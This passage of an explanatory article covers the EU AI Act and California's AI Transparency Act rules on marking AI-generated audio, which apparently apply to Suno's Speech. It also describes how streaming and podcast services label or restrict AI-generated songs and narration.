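Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of audio generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but in May EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. Speech came out in October, so Suno could have used the extra time only by arguing that Speech was part of an older system. Since December 2, the rule has applied in either case.

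Article 50 also requires people and companies that use an AI system professionally to disclose deepfakes. An audio deepfake is a recording that resembles real people or events and would falsely seem authentic, such as a fake interview with a real politician. For obviously artistic or fictional works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. The duty doesn't apply to a parent who makes a fox story at home.

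California's AI Transparency Act has applied since the same date in August. It covers generators with more than a million monthly users, which almost certainly includes Suno. Their providers must offer a free checking tool and put a hidden label in the images, video and audio they generate. The label must contain the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. 松尾 found these same five details in the v6 song, and Suno links its credentials to new transparency laws.

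The California law also requires the hidden label to be permanent or extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. A label that comes off easily would probably not meet that standard, so Suno may legally need a working watermark. The company must also let users add a disclosure that people can notice for themselves. Shulman wrote that artists and platforms should decide what to disclose, but these laws leave Suno less choice about the hidden marking.

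### Labels on streaming and podcast services

Music services have acted fastest, mostly against songs. On December 4, YouTube announced that fully AI-generated songs would no longer earn a share of music subscription revenue, though they can stay on the service. 松尾 points out that YouTube didn't explain how it would identify them. TIDAL plans to stop accepting such songs on December 9 and to remove those it already has. Deezer, which reported in October that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations. Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026) reports a mixed response to a voluntary standard for labeling AI-generated and AI-assisted music.

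These rules may not cover a bedtime story over piano, because it is unclear whether it counts as a song. Rules for spoken audio depend more on what creators declare. Apple's podcast guidelines ask creators to disclose, in both the audio and the episode information, when AI made a material part of the audio. YouTube asks for a disclosure when synthetic content could pass for a real person, place or event, so a talking fox would not require one. Spotify marks audiobooks that have a digital narrator.

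Someone who wants to be open about using Speech can begin the script with a sentence such as "An AI voice is reading this story". Listeners will still hear this sentence if the track is compressed or re-recorded from a loudspeaker, but anyone who wants to deceive them can cut it out.
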